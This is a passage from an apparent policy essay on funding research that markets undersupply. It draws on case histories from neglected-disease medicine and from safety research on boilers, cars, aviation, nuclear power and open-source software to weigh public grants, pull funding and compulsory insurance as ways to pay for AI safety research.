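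The Soviet Union also made major advances in weapons and space technology. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in orbit in 1961. Kornai treated military technology as an exception. The state badly wanted results there, spent heavily and faced a strong rival, so countries competed even though companies did not. It was slow to turn its lead in satellites into civilian services. The Soviet record suggests that a government can get innovation without profit where it cares about the goal and can see whether it has been reached. A government indifferent to a danger would have no such reason to pay for research on it.

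### Rate

There is fairly strong evidence that civilian public funding increases the total amount of useful research. Studies have used separate methods to examine single grants and whole budgets, and neither the patent counts nor the spending data show full crowding out. However, because funding also raises researchers' wages, a given budget buys less research than it appears to, especially when it grows quickly.

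The case for public funding is weaker on speed. If public AI safety funding took as long to work as the average American research budget, money approved in 2026 would have its clearest effects between 2034 and 2041. AI research should be faster, since an experiment on a language model may take weeks and researchers publish their results immediately. But legislatures would take just as long to approve budgets, and students would take just as long to finish doctorates. To get results within two or three years, a programme would have to rely on people already trained, and would face the shortage that Goolsbee described.

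### Direction

Studies of public funding provide less evidence on whether it moves research towards neglected problems. Governments do choose problems that companies would not. For example, public agencies paid for relatively more of the long cancer trials that companies avoided. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined budget changes that mostly had a stated mission, but they measured the effect on business productivity. A programme to reduce deaths from heart disease could succeed or fail without much effect on that measure.

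A funder also has limited control over how others use its results. Azoulay and colleagues found that half of the patents resulting from NIH grants were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. This is a bonus for a medical agency, since a cancer grant that leads to a heart drug can still save lives. It could be a drawback for AI safety. If a company used agency-funded research on how models represent their goals to build a more capable model, the study's method would count that as a success.

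More generally, patents and productivity are poor measures of safety because they can miss the accidents that research prevents. If a research team finds a flaw that would have caused an accident and every developer fixes it, nobody may file a patent and output may not change. Productivity could even fall slightly, because the developers spend time on the repair. Bryan and Williams note that GDP leaves out even some of the health benefits of research, which are much easier to observe than accidents that never happened. A government therefore can't use the high returns in these studies to estimate what it would gain from paying for safety research. Azoulay and colleagues chose patents because they can be traced to particular grants, and acknowledge that deaths and illness are closer to what people care about. A comparable study of AI safety would need a record of accidents and near misses,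 and a way to identify which research had prevented other accidents.

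## Case histories of medicines with few paying customers

Medicine offers some of the clearest cases of valuable research that can't earn a normal return. Trouiller and colleagues (2002), in *Drug development for neglected diseases*, found that only 16 of the 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. A drug for cancer or a disorder of the central nervous system was 13 times as likely to reach the market as a drug for a neglected disease.

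Later counts look much the same. *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000-11)* found that 37 of 850 new products, or 4%, were for neglected diseases, and only four of these were drugs with new active ingredients. Such diseases made up 10.5% of the world's burden of illness and early death in that period, according to *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* counts 13 American approvals for tropical diseases, malaria and tuberculosis since 2008, against more than 1,000 for everything else. The counts use different definitions, so they can't show a trend. The gap between 4% and 10.5% is what one would expect if companies develop medicines for customers who can pay, but it doesn't prove undersupply, because some diseases are harder to treat than others.

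The shortage was in drug development, not basic science. *New Drugs for Neglected Diseases* points out that scientists knew an enormous amount about the parasites behind sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis, yet most of this work went no further than publication. Grants covered much of the early research, where Nelson and Arrow expected the shortage to be worst. The money ran out at the expensive later stage, which a company normally pays for because it expects customers.

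Spending has grown a great deal since then. In 1999, the world spent less than $70 million on drug research for malaria, tuberculosis, leishmaniasis and sleeping sickness combined, according to *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, which credits Trouiller's count with persuading people to spend more. Non-profit partnerships began to manage drug projects with help from companies, and Moran (2005) argued in *A Breakthrough in R&D for Neglected Diseases* that the old picture of neglect was out of date. The annual G-FINDER survey of this spending uses a wider definition that includes HIV. Its report *Smart Decisions* (Impact Global Health, 2025) put the 2023 total at $4.17 billion, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Governments provided 63%, a record low, and the Gates Foundation gave 83% of the philanthropic money. Funding fell by nearly $97 million more in 2024,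 the third fall in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*.

### Salt, sugar and water

Cholera and other severe diarrhoeal diseases kill mainly through dehydration. By the 1960s, doctors could save most cholera patients with an intravenous drip, but this required sterile fluid, needles and trained staff, which many patients could not reach. Drinking plain water does little, because the sick gut absorbs it poorly. Around 1960, physiologists worked out that glucose helps the gut absorb salt and that water follows the salt. A drink with the right amounts of sugar and salt can therefore replace the water and salt the patient is losing.

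No company had much reason to develop oral rehydration solution. Anyone can mix it, the ingredients cost a few cents, and the people who needed it most were poor. The American government paid for much of the research through cholera laboratories in Dhaka and Calcutta. Its motives were partly strategic, since the Dhaka laboratory began as a project of SEATO, a Cold War alliance. In 1968, David Nalin and Richard Cash reported from Dhaka that patients who drank the solution needed about 80% less intravenous fluid. The cost of the research is hard to estimate because the trials were small and the money came from the laboratories' general budgets, but it must have been tiny compared with the cost of developing a modern drug.

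In 1971, refugees from the war in Bangladesh filled camps across the Indian border, and cholera broke out. Dilip Mahalanabis, a doctor in one of the camps, was running out of intravenous fluid, so he gave patients the oral rehydration drink instead. The death rate there fell from around 30% to under 4%. This result persuaded many doctors, even though it did not come from a controlled experiment. The World Health Organization (WHO) began a worldwide programme in 1978, ten years after the Dhaka trial, and the Bangladeshi charity BRAC later taught the recipe to about 12 million households. A common estimate is that the treatment has saved more than 50 million lives, although better water and nutrition also reduced deaths from diarrhoea.

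The lack of profit doesn't explain the whole delay. Hemendra Nath Chatterjee had treated 186 cholera patients in Calcutta with a similar drink and published the results in 1953, but he had no comparison group and few doctors took notice. Many children with diarrhoea still don't get the treatment. In a 2024 experiment with health-care providers in India, Zachary Wagner and colleagues attributed 42% of the failure to prescribe it to providers' belief that patients don't want it, and only 5% to financial incentives. But if the treatment had been profitable, a company might have advertised it to those patients.

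### A vaccine built to a price

Epidemics of group A meningitis used to occur every few years across the dry belt of Africa from Senegal to Ethiopia. The worst on record, in 1996 and 1997, infected about 250,000 people and killed about 25,000. Companies already knew how to make vaccines that gave long-lasting protection against meningitis bacteria, and sold one against group C in Britain from 1999. But group A was rare in rich countries by then, and the governments that needed a vaccine had said they could pay no more than about 50 cents a dose.

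In 2001, WHO and the non-profit organization PATH started the Meningitis Vaccine Project with $70 million from the Gates Foundation. They treated the price as fixed and looked for a way to make a vaccine at that price. After talks with large Western manufacturers failed, the project got the first raw material from a Dutch company and a method of linking it to a carrier protein from scientists at the American drug regulator. The Serum Institute of India agreed to make the vaccine for about 40 cents a dose. Burkina Faso began mass vaccination with the vaccine, called MenAfriVac, in December 2010. Development cost less than $100 million, far below the usual figure for a new vaccine.

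Group A meningitis almost disappeared where countries vaccinated. More than 300 million people have had the vaccine, and donors paid for most of the campaigns. The manufacturer, the Serum Institute, had a commercial reason to take part because the project had taken on most of the cost and risk of development and the institute could expect very large orders. This resembles the first section's example of a grant that makes an unprofitable project worthwhile for a company.

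The project also benefited from starting late in the scientific process, when the type of vaccine was proven and the bacterium was known. The vaccine was cheap partly because it covered only one group of bacteria, and other groups later caused epidemics in the same countries. PATH and the Serum Institute have since developed MenFive, which covers five groups. According to PATH's *Moving the Needle* (2026), the British government paid for that work.

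### A company with something better to sell

Tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024, and the only licensed vaccine, first given in 1921, gives adults little protection against the disease in their lungs. The best candidate to replace it, M72/AS01E, has taken much longer to develop than MenAfriVac did. In 1994, the microbiologist Steven Reed took the idea to a company that is now part of GSK, according to a ProPublica investigation. The American, British, Dutch and Australian governments, the Gates Foundation and GSK all helped to pay for its development. In 2018, a trial with 3,575 participants showed that the vaccine cut the risk of developing the disease by about half.

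GSK did not take its tuberculosis vaccine into the final trial. The vaccine depends on an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. GSK used the same scarce adjuvant in its shingles vaccine, which earned more than $14 billion in about five years. A tuberculosis vaccine could also have made money, but far less. GSK's position resembled that of the company in the first section that could fund only one project, except that the scarce resource was an ingredient rather than money. In 2020, after nearly two years of negotiation, GSK licensed the vaccine to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit, but kept control of the adjuvant and the right to sell the vaccine in wealthier countries.

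GSK denies that it delayed the vaccine. It told ProPublica that it can't do everything and now sees its role in global health as doing the early development of products and handing them to others for the final trials. Its record lends this some support, since it had spent its own money on the vaccine for years, but it also had commercial reasons for spending it. The adjuvant came out of work on a malaria vaccine with the US Army, and a GSK executive told investors in 2016 that such work was not "just philanthropy". Unprofitable research can therefore attract some private money when it might produce a tool that can be used in profitable products.

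The final trial will cost about $550 million. Wellcome's *Funding for late-stage development of a tuberculosis vaccine candidate* lists up to $150 million from the charity itself and about $400 million from the Gates Foundation. WHO estimates that a vaccine this effective could save 8.5 million lives over 25 years and spare affected households $41.5 billion. Even allowing for the chance of failure and the cost of making and delivering the doses, the social return looks far larger than the cost of the trial.

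The trial began in March 2024. Gates MRI's *Gates Medical Research Institute and the Serum Institute of India Reach Agreement* (2026) gives late 2028 as the expected date for results, with applications to regulators from 2029. That would be 35 years after Reed's proposal. Much of that time is because tuberculosis research is usually slow, as few infected people fall ill in any one year. But almost six years passed between the promising result and the start of the final trial, and the wait would probably have been shorter for a vaccine with rich customers.

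The Serum Institute expects to invest more than $100 million of its own money preparing to make the vaccine before anyone knows whether it works. It must think donors and governments will buy it. Donors and governments may need to say soon that they will, because Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, warned in September 2026 that uncertain demand could discourage manufacturers from building enough capacity (allAfrica, *New 'Blockbuster' Tuberculosis Vaccines Could Save Seven Million Lives by 2050*, 2026).

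### An approved antibiotic and a bankrupt company

New antibiotics earn little even though their customers include hospitals in rich countries. Bacteria evolve resistance to whatever drugs doctors use, so doctors save a new antibiotic for patients whom the old ones can't help, and those patients take it for only a week or two. For everyone else, old antibiotics work well and cost very little. Much of a new drug's value lies in having it available if resistance spreads, which benefits people who may never take it or pay for it.

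Achaogen, a California company, developed the antibiotic plazomicin to treat resistant infections. Private investors backed the company, and the US government contributed more than $100 million. In June 2018 the Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for complicated urinary tract infections but rejected it for bloodstream infections, where doctors had fewer alternatives. Sales that year came to less than $1 million. The New York Times put the drug's development at 15 years and a billion dollars. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, and other companies bought the rights to plazomicin for a small fraction of what it had cost to develop. WHO added the drug to its list of essential medicines the same year.

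The narrower approval hurt sales, and a larger company might have survived a slow start, so the bankruptcy can't be attributed to the market alone. But public grants had helped fund the drug's trials without giving anyone a reason to keep selling it afterwards. In 2022 England's health service tried a different approach and began paying two companies a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year each for access to an antibiotic. One country's fees can't repay the cost of developing a drug, but they don't depend on how much of it doctors prescribe.

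A non-profit drug developer doesn't have to satisfy shareholders. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit founded in 2016, helped develop a newly approved gonorrhoea antibiotic, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. It still depends on companies for much of its expertise and manufacturing. Similar organizations do too, and they search for new medicines in chemical libraries that companies built for profitable work.

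### Paying for results in advance

Most of the money in these cases was push funding, which pays for research in advance whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding pays for results, and its best-known use in medicine is the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines for young children in those countries.

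The commitment addressed a hold-up problem. A vaccine company has to pay for its research and its factory before it agrees a price. Buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of making another dose, and the company has little choice but to accept. A company that foresees this will build too small a factory, or none. Promising a price before the company invests removes much of this risk.

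*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms. Gavi invited companies to compete for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the $1.5 billion fund equaled the share of that need it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, so each was entitled to $225 million. Gavi paid this as a bonus on the first doses it bought. Over ten years, 300 million doses at $3.50 would bring in $1.05 billion, so the bonus raised the average price to $4.25. It also gave companies much of the money earlier, when they had to pay for their factories. Tying the bonus to promised supply stopped a company from building a small factory and slowly collecting the whole fund.

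By 2018, nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were getting the vaccine, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate the number of lives saved at 700,000. However, they helped to design the programme, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. The vaccine might have reached these countries anyway, but later.

Critics such as the sociologist Donald Light objected that the donors were paying large companies for vaccines they had already developed. One vaccine was on sale in rich countries before the pledge, and versions suited to poorer countries were in late-stage trials, so the commitment can't have prompted the research behind them. Kremer and colleagues agree that the target was close to completion and that the main challenge at that stage is capacity. They compare the programme with Gavi's purchases of rotavirus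 vaccine, made without such a commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcus than for rotavirus, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have had the pneumococcal vaccine. One comparison between two vaccines is weak evidence, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, calls for more checks on its estimates.

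If the commitment affected research, the most likely example is a cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute, which qualified for the programme in 2019. The money still left in the fund may have encouraged the company, but it also received substantial push funding. Overall, the commitment seems to have increased capacity and sped up delivery, with at most a small effect on research. This fits Finkelstein's study of vaccine policies, in which new demand mainly affected the last stages of development.

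Critics also said that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues admit that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less. They reply that offering too little is more dangerous than offering too much, because children die if the companies refuse. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal.

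A commitment to pay for a product that doesn't yet exist would be a better test of whether pull funding creates research. Donors would not have to guess which laboratory will succeed, and would pay nothing if all failed. But *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best terms depend heavily on how far along the product is. For a distant target, reserving money for several companies weakens the reward for being first. Donors also have to describe a product they have never seen, and a company might meet the description with something nobody wants. Requiring receiving countries to pay part of the price guards against this. Politicians may still prefer closer targets, since a distant one might not produce anything until they have left office.

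### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

Replacing customers with donors makes research depend on the donors' budgets. In 2025 the United States, which had provided about three-quarters of international HIV funding, made deep cuts to its foreign aid. The Straits Times' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%, UNAIDS says* (2026) reports that international HIV funding fell by 18% to $7.3 billion, its lowest level in nearly two decades. Domestic spending in the affected countries kept the fall in total HIV funding to 6%. Other donors cut back too. The Global Fund, which pays for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, received $11.85 billion in pledges for 2026 to 2028 but needed $18 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026).

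Most of this money buys treatment and prevention, not research, but the cuts can still discourage research because these programmes are the customers for any new drug or vaccine. Research has also suffered directly. Business Day's *Aids gains threatened by more than $1.5bn drop in international financing* (2026) reports that the American government disrupted long-standing agreements between the NIH and scientists in poorer countries. Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026), which promotes the work of one non-profit drug developer, calls the loss of American support a significant blow to such organizations.

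The effect of the cuts on total research spending isn't clear yet, because the latest G-FINDER figures are for 2024, which predates them. GHTC (2025), a coalition that lobbies for global health research, says that interim bills in both houses of Congress largely rejected the cuts proposed for American health agencies.

Private funding has not been steady either. Drug companies' spending on neglected diseases fell by nearly a quarter, from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo. International pledges have been even less reliable. In 2018, governments promised $3 billion over five years for tuberculosis vaccine research but delivered only about 20% of it.

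Relying on a few donors is probably a bigger problem than relying on donors in general. When one government provides three-quarters of the money, a single election can disrupt a whole field. Committing a project's full cost upfront gives some protection. The M72 trial had its two foundations' money in place from 2023 and finished enrolling participants in April 2025, while American aid was collapsing. But a foundation can also change its mind, and research that depends largely on the Gates Foundation would then have few other funders available.

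### Needs that left no case

People remember oral rehydration and MenAfriVac because they worked. Failed projects fade from memory, and vaccines that nobody tried to develop leave no history to collect, so a set of case histories makes mission-driven funding look more reliable than it is. In one such failure, the US Agency for International Development spent about $60 million in the 1980s on malaria vaccine research that produced no usable vaccine, and prosecutors later charged the programme's director with financial crimes.

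Medicines that were nearly lost give some idea of what is missing. Eflornithine cures late-stage sleeping sickness, but its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients couldn't pay. Production resumed after doctors campaigned for it and another company found a market for the same substance in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. Otherwise, few people outside the field would know that the drug had existed.

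This problem affects Trouiller's count less because it covers all new drugs, including those for diseases with plenty of customers, but it still starts from finished products. A better study would list every serious disease in, say, 1975, and record which ones received research money, from whom, and with what result.

### Two differences from AI safety

A drug has an end point that researchers can test. The M72 trial will run until 110 of its 20,000 participants have developed tuberculosis of the lungs, according to Gates MRI's *Research Priorities*, and researchers will then count how many of them had the vaccine. If the two groups are equal in size and the vaccine halves the risk, about 37 of the cases should be among vaccinated people and 73 among the rest. A funder can therefore tell whether the vaccine worked, and a pull programme's contract can specify the result required. A similar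 contract might work for some AI safety tools, such as a filter that has to block a known type of misuse. It would be much harder to write one for a method meant to control systems that don't exist yet.

The other difference is who gains from the problem. Hardly anyone profits from tuberculosis, and although GSK had a more lucrative use for its adjuvant, it had no stake in the disease. An AI developer earns money from the system that may cause the harm, so it may have reason to avoid research that would delay a product or show it to be dangerous. Outside researchers may also need the developer's permission to study its models closely. On the other hand, developers are much richer than tuberculosis patients, and they depend on the safety of their products, whereas drug companies don't depend on the health of the very poor. Nobody can be charged for causing a neglected disease, but a government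 can make AI developers pay for safety research through liability or a levy on the industry.

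## Case histories of safety research in other technologies

Steamboats, cars, aircraft, nuclear reactors and software resemble AI more closely than tropical medicine does, because in each case the danger came from a product that people sold or gave away. The makers had a reason to make it safer, and sometimes a reason to avoid investigating its dangers. The same four questions apply to each case: who could have earned money from safety research, who paid for it, what prompted it, and how long people had known about the danger before the research began.

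### Steam boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that boiler explosions on American steamboats killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. According to *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, no ban followed because the session was nearly over and Congress had almost no information about boilers. A boat owner who paid for experiments would have made his own boats safer, but every other owner could have used the findings for free.

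In 1830 the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the House asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Letters in the Institute's *Explosions of Steam Boilers* show that its committee was already collecting accounts of accidents by July 1830. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran careful tests and blew up boilers in a quarry. The experiments disproved a common belief that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

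The findings spread slowly. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed another 500 copies, but few people on the western rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. A company with a product to sell would have had more reason to advertise the results.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, but their figures only weakly support this. Explosions per mile travelled on the western rivers fell by about 80% between the late 1820s and 1847–1851, a period when few boatmen could have read the research. The early rates are unreliable because they rest on a handful of explosions a year. Much of the improvement probably came from boilermakers and crews, who had their own reasons to avoid explosions. For example, the "doctor pump" kept water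 flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened.

The effect of regulation is easier to see. An 1838 law required inspections but gave inspectors no criteria, and it had no detectable effect. In 1852 Congress required yearly boiler tests at one and a half times working pressure. Over the next eight years, the explosion rate averaged little more than a third of the rate expected from the earlier pattern.

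The new rules also created a market for safety devices, though not always for ones that engineers wanted. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the controversy over the Evans safety guard, a patented device that the Treasury introduced under the 1852 law. When a rule guarantees sales of a device, its maker's return depends on persuading the regulator.

### Crash research and the seat belt

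By the early 1930s, about 30,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Carmakers and officials mostly tried to prevent crashes by improving drivers and roads. Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in 1917, wanted to know why some people live through a crash and others don't. In 1942 he began studying aircraft accidents at Cornell University's medical college with federal money, and his project turned to cars in the early 1950s. The armed forces, which were losing many men in road accidents, helped pay for it. Police and doctors sent in reports, and the researchers matched injuries to parts of the car. They found that people thrown out of a car were several times as likely to die as those who stayed inside.

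No carmaker could have charged its rivals for that discovery, although Ford and Chrysler contributed to the research from the mid-1950s. A company could try to sell a safer car, as Ford did in 1956 with stronger door latches, a safer steering wheel and optional seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. The evidence was thin, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before.

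In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, and in 1959 it introduced his three-point seat belt. It patented the design but let other carmakers use it free of charge. The research still had a private return, because it gave Volvo a reputation for safety that helped it sell cars for decades. The royalties Volvo gave up may have been small, since De Haven and a colleague already held an American patent on another three-point belt, and rivals could perhaps have designed their own.

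An open patent did not put seat belts in every car or get people to wear them. American rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore them. Belt use rose sharply after states made it compulsory.

### Aviation

Congress founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, mainly because Europe had pulled ahead in aircraft design. NASA replaced it in 1958. Most of NACA's work made aircraft faster and more efficient, but it also did safety research that no famous disaster had prompted. From the 1930s, for example, its engineers developed a way to keep ice off wings with heat from the engine exhaust.

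Research on wind shear followed a series of crashes. A microburst is a column of air that sinks beneath a storm and spreads out near the ground. An aircraft that flies through one meets a headwind and then a tailwind, and can lose so much lift that it hits the ground. After a crash in New York killed 113 people in 1975, the meteorologist Ted Fujita worked out that a microburst had caused it. Public agencies paid for field studies from 1978, but two more crashes, in 1982 and 1985, killed 290 people. In 1986 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a joint programme to develop a sensor that could warn pilots in time, and a NASA aircraft later flew through microbursts to test the designs. The FAA also required airlines to install warning equipment, which gave instrument makers customers. These companies then paid to develop radars for sale, after public agencies had funded the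 research that nobody could sell.

Some of the most useful safety knowledge comes from reports of near misses. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, which the FAA funds. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents on this model.

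### Nuclear power

The American government started researching reactor accidents before there were any commercial reactors. In 1954 its engineers destroyed a small reactor in Idaho to see what would happen if the reaction ran out of control. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for this work because it wanted a nuclear industry to exist, which gave it mixed motives. When tests around 1970 raised doubts about emergency cooling systems, some of the commission's researchers complained that managers discouraged them from speaking out and moved safety money into developing a new type of reactor. In 1974 Congress split the commission, separating regulation from promotion.

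Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act of the same year limited total liability to $560 million, or 8% of that figure, with $60 million from insurers and the rest from the government. In principle, a cap like this weakens an operator's reason to pay for research into the worst accidents. Its actual effect on research is hard to judge, because utilities might not have built any plants without it.

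In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Much of the relevant knowledge already existed. A federal study had concluded in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than most engineers assumed. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not go out in time.

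Nine months after the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, does research, collects good practices and grades each operator. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how the industry realized that its members were "hostages of each other", since one bad operator could turn the public against all of them. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but the industry's own insurer requires membership and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. INPO once forced out two top executives of a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but stresses that the regulator's power to revoke licences supports it.

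It worked partly because most of its members were local monopolies and did not compete with each other. They could usually pass their costs on to customers, and an operator lost nothing by sharing a safety improvement with another in a distant state.

### OpenSSL and the CVE list

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their users. By 2014 a large share of the world's websites depended on it, but it had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The project earned more from consulting, but clients paid for features and certificates they needed, and no one paid for a general review of the code.

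In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. Google's security staff and a Finnish company had found it independently, so companies were already paying for some of the research that protects shared software. Within three weeks of the announcement, about a dozen large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to support neglected free software. OpenSSL could then hire more developers.

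Like members of the "privileged group" in the first section, each of these companies had so much at stake that it could have profitably paid for the whole review alone. Since the private return was there, the likely reason none of them did is that hardly anyone at these companies had noticed how few people maintained the code. The new money was also spread too thinly to pay for finding every other weak point. In 2021 researchers discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, another free component that volunteers maintained and companies used widely.

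The CVE list gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The non-profit MITRE launched it in 1999, 11 years after the first major internet worm, and runs it with American government money. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding would run out the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and some of the programme's board members announced a foundation to make the list less dependent on a single government. Security companies around the world rely on the list and contribute work to it, but they had no arrangement ready to replace the public money.

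### Insurers as a third source of money

An insurer that has already set its premiums saves money whenever research prevents an accident, so it can profit from safety research that no manufacturer would fund. But the benefits still spill over to its competitors. Suppose a project costs 30 and prevents claims worth 100 across the car industry, because any manufacturer can copy the result. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save 20, and so lose 10 by funding the project alone. If all the insurers share the cost, they gain 70 in total, at least until competition forces them to lower their premiums.

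This may be why insurers have often funded research jointly. In 1893 they sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. He persuaded them to pay for a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. It later charged manufacturers for its tests, since its label made their products easier to sell. Car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. CSIS credits the institute's crash-test ratings with shaping car design for decades, although the best-known ratings began only in 1995.

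A single insurer can also fund safety work if it keeps most of the benefit. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded and more than 1,000 people died. It sold inspections and insurance together and spent much of its income on inspectors. Each inspection protected a boiler that Hartford insured, so competitors gained little from it. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses than competing insurers do.

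### Compulsory insurance for frontier AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) proposes using this mechanism for AI. Trout divides AI safety research into small improvements to established methods and exploratory work that needs scientific breakthroughs. Companies have extensively refined established methods such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Trout expects the upfront costs and copying mentioned in the first section to matter most for exploratory work, such as finding ways to build AI systems with provable safety guarantees. He strongly suspects that there is too little exploratory work, but he infers this from the nature of the work and doesn't measure it.

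He considers public grants essential and compulsory insurance an addition to them. If all the leading developers had to buy catastrophe insurance from the same insurer, that insurer would benefit from research that made any of them safer. The developers could also own the insurer, as nuclear operators do. Buying insurance would then effectively make each developer part of a shared research programme.

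His proposal depends on several conditions. The law should apply only to the few most advanced developers and to specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. The insurer could not be the developer's own subsidiary, because a subsidiary would do what its parent wanted. The law should also make developers pay for harm without proof of negligence. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might prefer to keep the whole industry's standards low, because courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry.

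Ordinary insurers are unlikely to offer this much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and mostly to refuse anything much above $500 million. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form their own insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers form a pool if the developers didn't. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $200 million a year. Most of that might have to go into reserves for claims, so the amount left for research is unknown.

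The scheme would also fund only part of the research that motivates it. Trout accepts that an insurer can't be expected to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products. He expects more money for tests of dangerous abilities, methods of controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and possibly research on how models work internally. He works for a company that insures AI but states that it did not fund the paper.

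The main objection comes from the record of cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers had too little data to predict attacks and relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. Insurers usually based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security saved a customer little. After an attack, some of the lawyers whom insurers supplied avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came up in court. This reduced liability but left researchers without data they need. Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to assess, except for visible and frequent accidents such as self-driving car crashes.

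Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable and credits the same insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Both accounts may be right, because insurers can spread a known safeguard without the data or the incentive to discover a new one. Trout answers the objection by arguing that an insurer can demand specific safeguards even if it can't price the risk precisely, and that developers could lend their engineers to an insurer they owned. He acknowledges that insurance works poorly for harms that are diffuse, appear late or have no clear culprit, and he takes seriously the danger that private oversight would slow the growth of public expertise.

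Insurance can't replace liability either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law already holds them liable for it. Many insurers are also moving away from covering AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, no more than a fortieth of the coverage Trout proposes.

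### Disaster, liability and shared harm

The cases suggest that safety research may get funded because of a visible disaster, legal liability, or the risk that an accident at one company will hurt the whole industry.

| Research or safety work | Who could earn from it | Who paid | What set it off | Time since the danger was known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler experiments, 1831–36 | Boat owners, a little | US Treasury | Helen McGregor explosion | About 15 years |
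| Cornell's research on car crashes | Carmakers, a little | Government, then also Ford and Chrysler | De Haven's own crash and military losses | About 20 years |
| Volvo's three-point belt | Volvo, through its reputation | Volvo | No single event | Decades |
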